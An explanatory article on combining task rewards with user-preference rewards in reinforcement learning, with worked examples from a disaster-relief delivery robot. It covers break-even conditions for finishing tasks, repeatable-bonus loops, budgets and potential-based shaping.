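# Adding preference rewards to a task reward without losing the task

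## Task rewards, preference rewards and the meaning of task feasibility

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. A designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each action the agent takes, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to make the total as large as possible. Engineers use the method for game-playing programs, robots and language models. Roy (2024) explains in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the method is appealing partly because the designer must be able to rate a solution but need not know one in advance. A weakness, according to the same thesis, is that a reward function typically leaves out some of what its designer values.

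People often care how an agent does a task as well as whether it finishes. The task reward measures whether the agent completes the task and how efficiently. A preference reward is added for how the agent does it, such as a penalty for entering a dangerous area or a bonus for a short answer. Adding one changes which behaviour scores best, and that behaviour may do worse on the task.

### A robot that delivers supplies

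*Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which a language model writes reward code from a user's instructions. In the paper's Rescue World simulation, a robot moves over a grid representing a disaster area, picks up food and medical supplies, and carries them to a delivery point. It earns 30 points for each delivery and loses 1 point for each time step.

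The state consists of the map, the robot's position and what the robot is carrying at one time step, which the simulation encodes as 407 numbers. An action is one of six elementary moves (up, down, left, right, pick up, drop). A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The standard model of such problems, the Markov decision process, assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the policy needs no memory of earlier steps.

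The return is the total reward over one run, and the horizon is the number of steps after which a run must end. Many designers also apply a discount γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the further off they are:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. Qian and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 1 in Rescue World, so a delivery is worth 30 points no matter when it happens, and only the penalty for each step encourages the agent to hurry. With a lower γ, later rewards count for less. Roy's rule of thumb is that an agent takes account of roughly 1/(1−γ) steps, or about 100 steps when γ is 0.99.

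A full run in Rescue World has four supplies, and delivering them earns at most 120 points. Robots that learned from the task reward alone averaged about 79 points, which corresponds to about 41 steps.

### The composite reward

The user of this robot also wants it to avoid yellow danger zones while it carries supplies, although it may cross them on the way to a pick-up. The task reward does not depend on the zones, and robots that learned from that reward alone crossed them freely. When Qian and colleagues scored those robots with an expert's danger-zone penalty, the robots lost 16.5 points per run on average, and none achieved the best possible score.

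To include the wish, the designer trains the robot on a composite reward, the weighted sum of task reward and preference reward:

R(s, a) = r(s, a) + w₁p₁(s, a) + … + wₙpₙ(s, a)

Here r is the task reward for action a in state s, each p is one preference component, and each w is its weight. Some designers omit the weights and scale the components themselves instead.

Whether the preference has any effect depends on its weight. Suppose the robot has just picked up some food and can take three routes to the delivery point. One takes 4 steps, 2 of them in a danger zone. Another takes 8 steps with 1 in a zone, and the last takes 10 steps with none. The task reward for these routes is 26, 22 and 20 points. With a 1-point penalty for each step in a zone, the totals become 24, 21 and 20, and the robot still takes the shortest route. With a 5-point penalty, the totals are 16, 17 and 20, and the safe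 route is best. Qian and colleagues print reward functions with penalties of both sizes. One deducts 1 point for entering a zone with a load, and another deducts 5 for each step there during a delivery.

No penalty for zone steps makes the 8-step route the best of the three. It beats the safe route only if the penalty per zone step is less than 2 points, and it beats the shortest route only if the penalty is more than 4. Yet a user might reasonably choose it as a compromise. Roy describes the general limitation that a weighted sum can find only the convex parts of the Pareto front, the set of policies that cannot improve on one reward without losing on another. It misses compromises where the front curves inward.

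Weights are also hard to choose by inspection. According to Roy, the effect of a new reward term is difficult to foresee because rewards accumulate over time, discounting changes their relative size, and the components compete. For the robot, a delivery 20 steps away is worth 30 points when γ is 1, about 24.5 when γ is 0.99, and about 3.6 when γ is 0.9. When γ is 0.9, a single immediate 5-point penalty outweighs the delivery, even though the designer has changed neither the delivery reward nor the penalty.

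### Why the task reward can stay the same

A designer can write the task reward once and keep it, because what counts as a delivery is the same for every user. Preferences differ between users and between occasions, and each one needs its own reward term. One user of Rescue World wants the robot to finish all supplies of one type before starting on the other; another might want it to alternate. In a simulated kitchen that Qian and colleagues also use, the task is to move apples and eggs to the sink, and the user wants the robot to stay away from a stool only when it is handling eggs. According to Qian and colleagues, the work of designing the task reward is spread over many uses, while the work of designing preference rewards grows in proportion to the number of behaviours that people ask for.

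Reusing a task reward means fitting the new preference term to a reward that someone else may have written and scaled. Qian and colleagues withhold the task reward's code from the language model that writes the preference terms because, they argue, only the reward signal is accessible in realistic settings. But they tell the model the task reward's approximate size, because a preference term that is too small has no influence on learning and one that is too large can destabilise it.

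### Subtasks and two levels of policy

Designers of agents for long tasks often split the policy into two levels. A high-level policy selects a subtask, also called an option, which is a behaviour that lasts several steps, such as "deliver the food". A low-level policy chooses elementary moves until that subtask ends. Rescue World has four subtasks, which are going to and delivering each of the two types of supply, and a full run needs eight high-level selections instead of about forty. Each level has its own composite reward. The low-level policy learns from a reward for progress on the current subtask plus a preference term. This term may depend on the subtask, so it can penalise danger zones during deliveries only. The high-level policy learns from the task reward accumulated over a subtask plus a preference term that may depend on the previous subtask, as a preference about the order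 of deliveries requires. A flat reward depends only on the current state and elementary action.

### Exploration bonuses and auxiliary tasks

An exploration bonus looks much like a preference reward on paper, but it serves a different purpose. It rewards the agent for visiting unfamiliar situations, to help it find good behaviour sooner. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the usual formula, the task reward plus η times the bonus, where the designer can reduce η during training. A composite reward with one component has the same formula. But the exploration bonus is a training aid, and if it persists it may bias the agent away from the best policy for the task. A preference reward such as a danger-zone penalty is meant to change the final policy, so letting it fade would defeat its purpose.

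The same distinction applies to reward shaping in general, the practice of adding a signal to speed up learning. Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that in the classical setting, performance is still evaluated by the original objective. With preferences, the evaluation criterion is broader, because the user judges the robot on its conduct as well as its deliveries.

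Exploration bonuses can displace a task in the same way as preference rewards. *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a simulated robot arm that earns a reward for picking up and placing an object, plus a bonus when it is in a situation where it can influence the object. If the bonus is weighted too heavily, it dominates the task reward.

A bonus may also fail to produce the behaviour it is named for. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, construct a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At startup the agent either inspects the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, or keeps a display of random digits and colours running. Two published bonuses give more reward for observations to which a predictor assigned a low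 probability. At every discount below 1, the policies that maximise these bonuses are exactly the ones that skip the inspection, because the random display keeps generating reward without revealing anything. This is a mathematical result about a purpose-built environment, but the same caution applies to preference rewards, because the name of a reward term does not determine which behaviour maximises it.

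An auxiliary task trains the agent's neural network to make predictions. Roy writes the training objective as the expected return minus a weighted sum of prediction losses, which again resembles a composite reward. The policy and the predictions typically share the first layers of the network, so learning to predict improves the internal representation that the policy uses. Training the delivery robot to predict whether the next cell is a danger zone would help it represent the zones better, but would still give it no incentive to avoid them.

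### Three senses of task feasibility

Designers want an added preference reward to preserve task feasibility, meaning that the agent still completes the task. The phrase covers three different conditions.

Feasibility in the environment means that some policy can complete the task. It depends on the map, the available actions and the horizon. An added reward cannot change it, because the probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of the starting state, the policy's actions and the environment's responses, and the reward is not a term in that product. Blocking the danger cells with walls could make a delivery impossible, but a penalty of any size leaves every route open.

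A task is feasible under the composite reward if the policy with the highest expected return, including the preference terms, completes the task. An added reward can break this condition. Suppose a robot has one supply left to deliver and is 10 steps from the delivery point. Delivery earns 30 points, each step loses 1 point, and every route spends 8 of its steps in danger zones, which carry a further penalty of 5 points per step. Delivering therefore yields 30 − 10 − 40 = −20 points. If 15 steps remain before the run ends, waiting in a safe cell yields −15 points, so the best policy keeps the supply and lets time run out. Without the danger penalty, delivering would yield 20 points.

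A task is feasible in training if the learning algorithm arrives at a policy that completes it. Viteri and colleagues distinguish this condition from the previous one. They study the best policies for a reward directly, to separate what the reward encourages from the difficulty of finding such policies, and they add that optimality under an objective does not imply anything about training performance. A robot that moves almost at random early in training may run into many penalties before its first successful delivery. It could learn from them to leave supplies where they are, even on a map where delivering would score best. An imperfect learner can also settle on delivering when waiting would have scored higher.

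The word "feasible" is also used in constrained reinforcement learning, where the designer maximises one reward subject to limits on others. Roy describes a policy as feasible if it satisfies all the limits. One such limit is a task floor, the minimum task performance a policy must reach before preferences count.

Experiments mostly measure feasibility by training policies. Qian and colleagues train policies on each candidate reward and measure the share of candidates whose policies complete the task. They also train policies on preference rewards hand-written by experts. In Rescue World and the household kitchen, these rewards cover both the high and low levels. In a third environment, a salad-making game, they cover only the high level because the low-level policies are fixed. Qian and colleagues report combined task and preference scores, so subtracting the preference scores gives the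 average task reward.

| Environment | Task reward | Average after training on the task reward alone | Average after adding expert preference rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue World | +30 per delivery, −1 per step | 79.04 | 78.15 |
| Household kitchen | +10 per object placed in the sink, −0.1 per step | 31.59 | 27.61 |
| Salad game | +1 per salad, −0.01 per step | 0.75 | 0.70 |

The losses are about what detours would cause. At the stated penalty per step, they equal roughly 1 extra step in Rescue World, 40 in the household kitchen and 5 in the salad game. Any loss of task performance caused by a preference reward counts as crowding out, but a user who asks a robot to walk around a stool has in effect agreed to some of it. In return, 80% of the policies in Rescue World and all of them in the other two environments reached the best possible preference scores. Even so, the experts' success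 depended on choosing the right reward values. In the household kitchen, whether the agent learned to alternate between apples and eggs was highly sensitive to the scale of the reward.

When a trained agent fails to complete its task, the completion rate alone is not enough to identify the cause. The composite reward may be higher for not finishing, which calls for new weights, or the algorithm may have missed a better policy that does finish, in which case the agent needs more or better training. In a grid small enough to list every state, a designer who knows how the environment responds can compute the best policy exactly and find out which cause applies. For most problems this takes too much computation, so the designer has to work out the incentives from the reward terms.

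## How a preference reward can make finishing the task not worth it

If a run ends when the agent completes the task, a designer can compare the total reward for finishing with the total for never finishing. Let B be the completion bonus and c the cost of each step. Finishing takes n steps and incurs preference penalties that add up to P. An agent that never finishes stays in the run for all H steps that the horizon allows, and incurs penalties P₀. Without discounting, the returns are:

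finishing: B − cn − P

not finishing: −cH − P₀

Finishing has the higher return only if

P − P₀ < B + c(H − n)

The right-hand side is the largest total penalty the agent can take on before finishing the task stops being worth it. It is the completion bonus plus the step costs the agent saves by ending the run early.

Suppose the Rescue World robot has one delivery left and is 10 steps from the delivery point. It earns 30 points for the delivery and loses 1 point for each step and 5 for each danger cell on the route. It could instead wait in a safe cell, so P₀ is 0. If the run has 10 steps left, waiting takes as long as delivering, so the allowance is 30 points and the two options tie when the route has six danger cells. If the run has 50 steps left, waiting takes 40 more steps than delivering, so the allowance is 70 points and the options tie at fourteen danger cells. A 10-step route can't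 contain that many, so with 50 steps left the delivery is worth making on any map.

Only the difference between P and P₀ matters, because a penalty that the agent receives either way cancels out. Energy and smoothness penalties apply mostly to movement, so an agent that stands still avoids almost all of them, and nearly the whole penalty counts against finishing. The danger-zone penalty applies only to a robot that is carrying supplies, so the robot can also avoid it by never picking anything up.

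### Horizon, discount and early endings

A longer horizon protects the task only through the step penalty c. If c is 0, the allowance is just B, however long the run. The allowance is also B if the run continues after the task is complete, because the agent then receives the penalty for all H steps whether it finishes or not. In the example with 50 steps left, either change would cut the allowance from 70 points to 30.

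Discounting reduces the allowance because the bonus comes at the end of the route and many of the penalties come before it. With discount γ, the allowance becomes

γⁿB + c(γⁿ − γᴴ)/(1 − γ)

and each penalty shrinks according to when it occurs. The table gives the values for the same delivery. The last column is the discounted cost of a route on which all 10 steps are in danger cells.

| Discount γ | Allowance, 10 steps left | Allowance, 50 steps left | Cost of 10 danger cells |
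|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 70.0 | 50.0 |
| 0.99 | 27.1 | 57.1 | 47.8 |
| 0.9 | 10.5 | 13.9 | 32.6 |

When γ is 0.9, a longer run barely helps, because the extra step penalties come late and are heavily discounted. The position of the danger cells now matters too. With 50 steps left, four danger cells at the start of the route are enough to make the delivery not worth it, but at the end of the route it takes six.

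Some runs can also end in failure, for example when a robot falls over or leaves the map. Suppose the agent can end the run this way after m steps and receives a failure penalty F. The allowance for finishing is then B + F − c(n − m). If the robot can leave the map after 2 steps without a failure penalty, the allowance is 30 − 8 = 22 points, and the penalties for five danger cells exceed it. The step penalty c now discourages finishing, because leaving early saves steps. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2022) warns more generally that bonuses can lead an agent to delay the end of a run and penalties can lead it to try to end the run as soon as possible.

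A penalty for running out of time makes waiting less attractive. *Sight Over Site* (2025), which trains a robot to inspect a target, gives a time-out the same penalty as another kind of failed ending. With a time-out penalty of F, the allowance rises to B + F + c(H − n).

Training methods that treat safety violations as partial endings can encourage those violations. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) describes a method that converts each violation into a termination probability δ and multiplies the reward for that step by 1 − δ. If the reward includes penalties, such as those for power use and abrupt movement, a violation shrinks them too. Suppose a step earns 1 point for the task and loses 3 in penalties. The total is −2 if the robot respects the limit, −1 if δ is 0.5, and 0 if δ is 1. The robot gains by breaking the safety limit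 whenever the penalties exceed the task reward. The paper avoids this by writing the penalty terms as positive rewards, which a violation then reduces.

### Bonuses that the agent can collect repeatedly

A preference bonus can instead keep the agent from finishing, because staying in the run lets it collect more of the bonus. Suppose the agent can earn a bonus b every k steps. Repeating the behaviour for all H steps of the run earns H(b/k − c), while finishing the task in n steps earns B − cn. If b is less than ck, each repetition loses points, so the agent has no reason to continue. If b is greater than ck, repetition beats finishing in any run that is long enough. A longer horizon therefore makes a repeatable bonus more harmful, even though it protects the task against penalties.

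*Motion-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Object Localization* (2026) reports this failure in an agent that moves a box over an image until the box fits an object. The agent may take up to 15 steps and receives a bonus for choosing to stop, which is at most 6 points for a typical final fit. An added motion term needed to average only 0.4 points per step to match that bonus over 15 steps. It added up to much more, so the agent always got more reward by using every step than by stopping. The trained agent no longer used its stop action and jittered until it ran out of steps. With a penalty on abrupt changes of direction in place of the motion term, the average stop probability rose from 0.50 to 0.69 over 70 passes of training. The penalty fixed the problem here, but penalties of this kind can also discourage movement.

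Qian and colleagues show a generated reward function that appears to contain a repeatable bonus. It is a flat reward for the household kitchen task in the iTHOR simulator, where the user wants the robot to alternate between apples and eggs. The code gives 5 points for any pick-up or placement action, as long as the table still holds an object of the type due next. It infers that type from the contents of the sink, so an apple is due if the sink has none. The code does not check whether the robot is near an object or whether the action succeeds.

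At the start of a run, the sink is empty and the apples are on the table, so the first attempted pick-up earns 5 points. If it fails, nothing has changed, so the next attempt earns another 5. In the prompt given to the language model, the task reward is 10 points per delivery, with a penalty of 0.1 per step. Three attempts would therefore earn 15 − 0.3 = 14.7 points, more than the reward for a delivery.

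A successful delivery can earn the 5-point bonus twice, once for the pick-up and once for the placement, so it is worth up to 20 points before step costs. But according to the prompt, a delivery can take up to 60 steps, and 60 failed attempts would earn 294 points. Progress on the task also eventually ends the bonus, which stops once an apple is in the sink and no eggs are left on the table. The step cost is too small to prevent this, and the printed environment code sets it even lower, at 0.01.

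This interpretation comes from reading the code, and Qian and colleagues do not say how this candidate performed. According to the prompt, the robot can pick up or place an object only when it is close enough, so the environment may block attempts from farther away. They mention "incorrect reward accumulation" from flat rewards in this kitchen, but attribute it to code that misidentified the objects.

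The function receives the state before the action takes effect, so it cannot detect whether an attempt succeeds. It could still have checked how far the robot was from the object, because the state includes both positions. Potential-based shaping, covered in the next section, rules out profitable loops by construction.

### Reports from robots and games

The most systematic evidence on penalty weights comes from a game-like navigation task that Roy, Girgis and colleagues built at the games company Ubisoft. An agent must reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy 99% of the time. Roy and colleagues tried seven penalty weights for each requirement, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained an agent with every combination for 3 million steps.

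When the marker requirement was the only one, all seven agents met it, and many of those with weights from 0.1 to 2 navigated well. Once the lava penalty was added, only 2 of 49 agents met both requirements and navigated well. With all three penalties, none of the 343 agents met every requirement and navigated well. Some agents failed because their weights were too low and they ignored the requirements, and others because their weights were too high and they neglected the goal. Each combination of weights appears to have had only one trained agent, so chance may explain some of the failures. The results are still a strong reason not to choose several weights by guesswork.

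The weight on an action penalty can also be too high or too low. *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025) studies a task in which an agent must meet a required end condition with as few actions as possible. A weight of 0.12 worked. At 1.2, agents violated the end condition more often, and at 0.012, the number of actions did not fall. The experiments used three random seeds.

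Other robot papers identify standing still as a risk and design the reward to prevent it. *Learning Energy-Efficient Air–Ground Actuation for Hybrid Robots on Stair-Like Terrain* (2026), which trains a robot with wheels and propellers, notes that rewards for good posture can favour standing still. Its reward therefore combines stability with task progress and terms for how the run ends. Electrical energy has a weight of 4 and vertical thrust a weight of 1.5, but the terms differ in size, so the weights alone do not show which term dominates. *Sight Over Site* adds a movement term to keep the inspection robot from rotating in place indefinitely, and reports that the term was particularly effective at getting the robot out of such local minima. Neither discussion gives a success rate for a robot trained without the safeguard.

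A designer who adds a collision penalty must also decide whether a collision ends the run. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), a robot arm must reach a goal among pillars. In preliminary experiments, a collision ended the run, and agents trained without an extra reward term to guide them around obstacles collapsed to a 100% collision rate. The experimenters then let the arm pass through the pillars with a penalty of 0.2 per step. The final reward also weights progress at 1.0 and smoothness at 0.03, and includes a constant penalty for every step. One possible explanation for the collapse is that an early collision would have spared the arm further step penalties, but the paper treats it as a failure to learn.

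Preference scores below 1 can also shrink the task reward when they multiply it. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) examines reward functions that language models wrote for robots, including Ant, a simulated four-legged walker. In several functions written by the model Claude, the reward for forward speed is multiplied by one score for heading and another for staying upright. If those scores are 0.5 and 0.4, the walker receives only a fifth of the reward for its speed. The functions also include many penalties for instability, height, actions and joints. A walker that has not yet learned to balance may therefore earn little for moving forward. The paper recommends keeping progress as a direct reward.

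Task success collapses most clearly when the bonus B is zero. *RLVP* (2026) studies penalties for specific bad actions, such as running a destructive command. With a penalty and no outcome reward, task success fell to zero on every seed, because the agent could best avoid penalties by not acting. Every configuration without a penalty kept making progress. The paper recommends keeping the outcome reward as the main incentive and pairing each penalty with a credit for doing what is required. Its full method, which adds annealing and demonstrations of compliant behaviour, was the only one that consistently achieved high task success with almost no violations.

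### Telling a bad objective from failed training

When an agent stands still, the designer can check whether the problem is the reward or the training by comparing the learned policy with one known to complete the task, scoring both under the same composite reward. If the completing policy scores higher, the training algorithm failed to find a better policy. If it scores lower, the problem is the reward, which favours not finishing.

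The robot whose last delivery lies 10 steps away through 8 danger cells may learn to wait in a safe cell. With 15 steps left, waiting scores −15 and delivering scores −20. Waiting is the better choice under this objective, so the designer should change the weights or the step cost. With 50 steps left, waiting scores −50 and delivering still scores −20. Delivering is already the better choice, so the robot needs more or better training.

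The designer should use the best available completing policy for this comparison, because a poor one may score below the learned policy even when a better route would score above it. A policy trained on the task reward alone is an adequate starting point, but it may incur avoidable penalties because it wasn't trained on the preferences. A scripted route that avoids most of those penalties gives a fairer comparison.

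The objective can still be flawed when completing the task scores higher than the policy the robot learned. Suppose the robot has 15 steps left and has learned to wait inside a danger cell, which scores −90. Delivering scores −20, so training failed. But waiting in a safe cell scores −15, which is better than delivering, so better training alone would teach the robot to wait somewhere safer.

Both policies must face the same starting positions, horizon and discount, and must be scored with the reward code from training. In their main results, Qian and colleagues score all policies under one composite reward, which includes preference rewards written by experts. In Rescue World, policies trained on the task reward alone average 73.80 points, and policies trained with the experts' own two-level rewards average 97.15. These scores allow a fair comparison of behaviour, but they cannot diagnose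 a failure caused by a generated reward, because the failed policy learned from different code. To check the kitchen reward for the suspected loop, a designer would have to score a completing policy and the learned policy under the printed code for that reward.

The allowance also shows how penalties early in training can undermine a sound objective. Suppose an early version of the robot completes one attempt in five, with 50 steps left in the run, and its other attempts last until time runs out. The expected allowance is then a fifth of 70, or 14 points, and the penalty for three danger cells is 15, so a robot at that skill level does better by waiting. *RLVP* describes an extreme case in which every attempt in a batch fails. The outcome reward is then the same for all of them, so the penalty is often the only signal to learn from.

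The test would also help explain why the robot arm collided in every run. If a scripted path around the pillars had scored higher than the learned policy under the preliminary reward, this would have supported the paper's view that the arm failed to learn.

### Reward budgets and Assistax

Some designers try to keep preference rewards from crowding out the task by capping their total. *Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of simulated care tasks in which a robot arm helps a person with scratching, bathing, arm movement, feeding and tooth brushing. The simulated person has preferences about the arm's speed and contact force, and dislikes repeated new touches. By default, the speed reward gives its full value between 0.06 and 0.14 metres per second, and the force reward between 1.5 and 3.5 newtons. Each reward decreases outside its range, so an arm that neither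 moves nor touches the person gets only about 4% of the full value of either.

The designers set a fixed budget K for the preference rewards. If the weights for speed, force and efficient action are w₁, w₂ and w₃, each component pays at most

K × wᵢ / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃)

The three maxima always add up to K, so a stronger preference for speed increases speed's share without raising the total. This limit does not include the penalty for new touches. The code also multiplies the whole preference reward by a global factor, so a factor above 1 would raise the limit.

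Hinckeldey and colleagues describe the budget as 40 to 50% of the maximum attainable reward per step. Their published upper bounds for a whole run do not fit a single definition of that percentage. Subtracting the task maximum from the combined maximum gives these values:

| Task | Maximum task return | Maximum preference return | Preference as share of task maximum | Preference as share of combined maximum |
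|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scratching | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% | 50% |
| Bed bathing | 1,156 | 1,156 | 100% | 50% |
| Arm assistance | 11,280 | 4,512 | 40% | 29% |
| Feeding | 4,700 | 1,880 | 40% | 29% |
| Tooth brushing | 3,140 | 1,256 | 40% | 29% |

If runs have a fixed length and the task gives reward at every step, the cap limits an arm that ignores the feeding task and satisfies every preference to at most 40% of the task maximum. Any policy that earns more than that from the task alone will beat it. In scratching, preferences can give as much reward as the task, so the cap provides no such guarantee. Hinckeldey and colleagues note that the upper bounds are not achievable in practice. If the best possible feeding policy earned only a third of the task maximum, even preference rewards capped at 40% could outweigh it.

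Capping the preference reward at each step does not limit its total over a run, so when finishing the task ends the run, an arm can score more by not finishing. Bed bathing ends early once the arm has wiped all 52 target points. The task reward gives points for being close to the nearest unwiped point, plus a bonus for each newly wiped one. The published maximum of 1,156 matches 1,000 steps at 1 point each plus 52 bonuses of 3 points. If that is how the maximum was calculated, the preference reward can reach 1.16 points per step. With 100 steps left, wiping the last point would earn 3 points but forfeit up to 100 points for closeness and 116 for preferences. An arm that stayed 6 centimetres from the last point would still get about 96% of the closeness reward. The task reward alone already creates this incentive, and the preference reward roughly doubles it. This follows from the published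 rules, but the paper does not report that any trained arm behaved this way.

Hinckeldey and colleagues found no meaningful difference in performance with and without preference rewards, averaged over the five tasks and 16 seeds. This result is more encouraging because they had tuned the training settings without preference rewards. But they compared normalised returns rather than completion rates, so a gain on preferences could hide a loss on the task. In a separate test, they trained robots with 5 simulated people and tested them with 625 others. Performance dropped significantly, almost entirely because the robots adapted poorly to new preferences, which suggests that the task itself suffered little.

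To keep finishing the task worthwhile, a budget has to limit the total penalty over the whole run. For the delivery robot with a 10-step route and no discounting, the penalties for ten danger cells must add up to less than the allowance. The penalty per cell must therefore be less than 7 points when 50 steps are left, and less than 3 points when only 10 are left.

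## Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged, and what they cannot express

A budget limits how far added rewards can pull an agent away from its task. A designer can also restrict the added rewards to a form that cannot change the best policy. Potential-based shaping, the best-known method of this kind, was a response to failures like the one with a simulated bicycle.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned a reward on the part of each circle that headed towards the goal.

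Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the problem with a row of four positions that has a goal at the end. The agent loses 1 point for each move, earns 100 for reaching the goal, and earns a bonus of 3 for each move towards it. Moving forward and then back yields 3 − 2 = 1 point, so without a time limit the agent can earn more than 100 points by going back and forth. Subtracting 3 points for each move away from the goal fixes this, because the round trip then loses 2 points, as it would without the bonus.

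### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general method. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be minus the distance to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and gives back the potential of the state it leaves. Over three steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

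[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of the two states in between cancel, which makes this a telescoping sum. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains.

The starting state does not depend on the policy, so if the term for the last state is zero, shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount, −Φ(s₀). The ranking of policies does not change, whatever the potential, even a badly chosen one. The best policy remains the best, and, as Klassen notes, near-optimal policies remain near-optimal. Single steps around a loop can still earn extra reward, but according to Bahrpeyma, no policy can raise its total by looping.

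### How the run must end

The remaining term γⁿΦ(sₙ) depends on where the run ends, and therefore on the policy. It shrinks to zero in a task that never ends, provided γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. For tasks that end, the usual solution is to set the potential of every terminal state to zero.

Time limits need the same care. Suppose the potential in Rescue World is minus the number of steps to the delivery point. γ is 1 there, so discounting does not shrink the last potential. A robot that runs out of time 2 steps from the delivery point scores 8 points more than one that runs out of time 10 steps away, although neither has delivered anything. Setting the potential to zero when time runs out removes this difference. But as *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out, if only the goal gives a task reward, every run that misses it then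 has the same return, however close it came.

With a discount and a long time limit, the leftover term may be small enough to ignore. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) uses a γ of 0.99 and a limit of 324 steps, so the leftover term is at most about 4% of the largest potential.

### The only additive form that is safe everywhere

Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any other added reward may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment.

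The reason is easiest to see without discounting. Suppose two paths join the same two states, and an added reward gives one path a higher total than the other. In some environment, the path with the lower total will be slightly better for the task, and the added reward will reverse the choice. To rule this out, the totals must be equal for every such pair of paths, which makes the added reward a difference of potentials.

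A reward that is not potential-based can still leave the best policy unchanged in a particular task. For example, a penalty for each step in a danger zone does not change the best route on a map where all routes cross the same number of danger cells. It changes the best route on other maps, so a designer must know the map to use it safely. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and* (2022) characterises all the reward changes that preserve the best policies in one given task, a wider set than potential-based shaping. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that giving a milestone bonus only once stops the agent from collecting it repeatedly but can still change which policy scores best.

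### A danger zone that refunds its own penalty

Suppose the designer of the delivery robot wants both the guarantee and the user's preference, and gives every danger cell a potential of −5 while the robot is carrying supplies. All other states have a potential of 0, and γ is 1. Entering the zone earns −5 − 0 = −5 points. Moving between danger cells earns −5 − (−5) = 0, and leaving the zone earns 0 − (−5) = +5, so the robot regains on exit the 5 points it lost on entry.

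The table compares this potential with an ordinary penalty for the three routes from the first section.

| Route | Task reward | With a penalty of 5 per zone step | With a potential of −5 in the zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 steps, 2 in a danger zone | 26 | 16 | 26 |
| 8 steps, 1 in a danger zone | 22 | 17 | 22 |
| 10 steps, none in a danger zone | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The ordinary penalty makes the safe route best, but the potential leaves all three task totals unchanged, so the robot still scores highest by driving through the zone. A potential of −500 would not help, because the robot would lose 500 points on entering the zone and regain them on leaving.

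The preference still has no effect when rewards are discounted. With γ at 0.99, the robot loses 4.95 points when it enters the zone, gains 0.05 for its second step there, and gains 5 when it leaves. The discounted sum of these amounts is zero. The reward for the second step is slightly positive, although the designer meant the zone to be unpleasant.

If the run ends while the loaded robot is in the zone, a terminal potential of zero returns the 5 points at that moment. Without this correction, the objective changes, but only by a single penalty for ending in the zone. The penalty is the same whether the robot spent one step there or twenty.

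The user wants the robot to take the 10-step route, but the task reward favours the 4-step route. Any method that preserves the best policy for the task must keep the 4-step route best, so choosing a different potential doesn't help. This guarantee rules out harmful distractions, but it also rules out every preference that would require the agent to behave differently. Making the robot favour the 10-step route requires an ordinary preference reward, kept within the break-even condition for finishing the task.

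### Choosing between equally good policies

A robot can sometimes satisfy a preference without losing any task reward. For example, if two 4-step routes lead to the delivery point and only one crosses a danger zone, the robot can take the other. Potential-based shaping cannot express even this preference, because it changes both routes' returns by the same amount and leaves the routes tied.

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states two conditions an added reward must meet to preserve the whole set of best policies. All actions that were optimal for the task must remain equally good, and every other action must remain strictly worse. A tie-breaking rule meets only the second condition.

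The safest way to break ties is to keep the preference out of the reward sum. The designer first finds the policies with the best task return, then picks the one that best satisfies the preference. Lexicographic learning, covered in a later section, follows this order.

A small ordinary bonus or penalty can also break ties, but only within a limit. A policy that is worse at the task must not gain more in preference reward than it gives up in task return. If the designer does not know which policies will earn the preference reward, the worst case is that the second-best policy earns the most possible and the best policy the least. The tie-breaker is then safe only if

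w(Pₘₐₓ − Pₘᵢₙ) < J₁ − J₂

where J₁ is the best task return, J₂ is the best return among policies that fall short of it, and Pₘₐₓ and Pₘᵢₙ are the largest and smallest total preference rewards. The weight is w.

In Rescue World, a single wasted step loses 1 point, so the gap J₁ − J₂ is at most 1 point. Suppose the shortest routes have at most ten steps in the danger zone, and each of those steps loses 0.05 points. The penalty on a shortest route is then at most 0.5 points, so a longer route cannot make up for its extra steps by avoiding the zone. If one of the two 4-step routes has two steps in the zone, it scores 25.9 points, and the robot prefers the safe route, which scores 26. But if each step in the zone loses 0.3 points, a shortest route with ten of them loses 3 points, and a detour that avoids the zone scores higher because its two extra steps lose only 2.

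This limit protects the best possible task performance, not just completion, so it is much stricter than the break-even condition, which allowed total penalties of 30 or 70 points in the earlier example. Even a bonus of 0.05 points per step can exceed the limit, because it adds up to 2.5 points over 50 steps.

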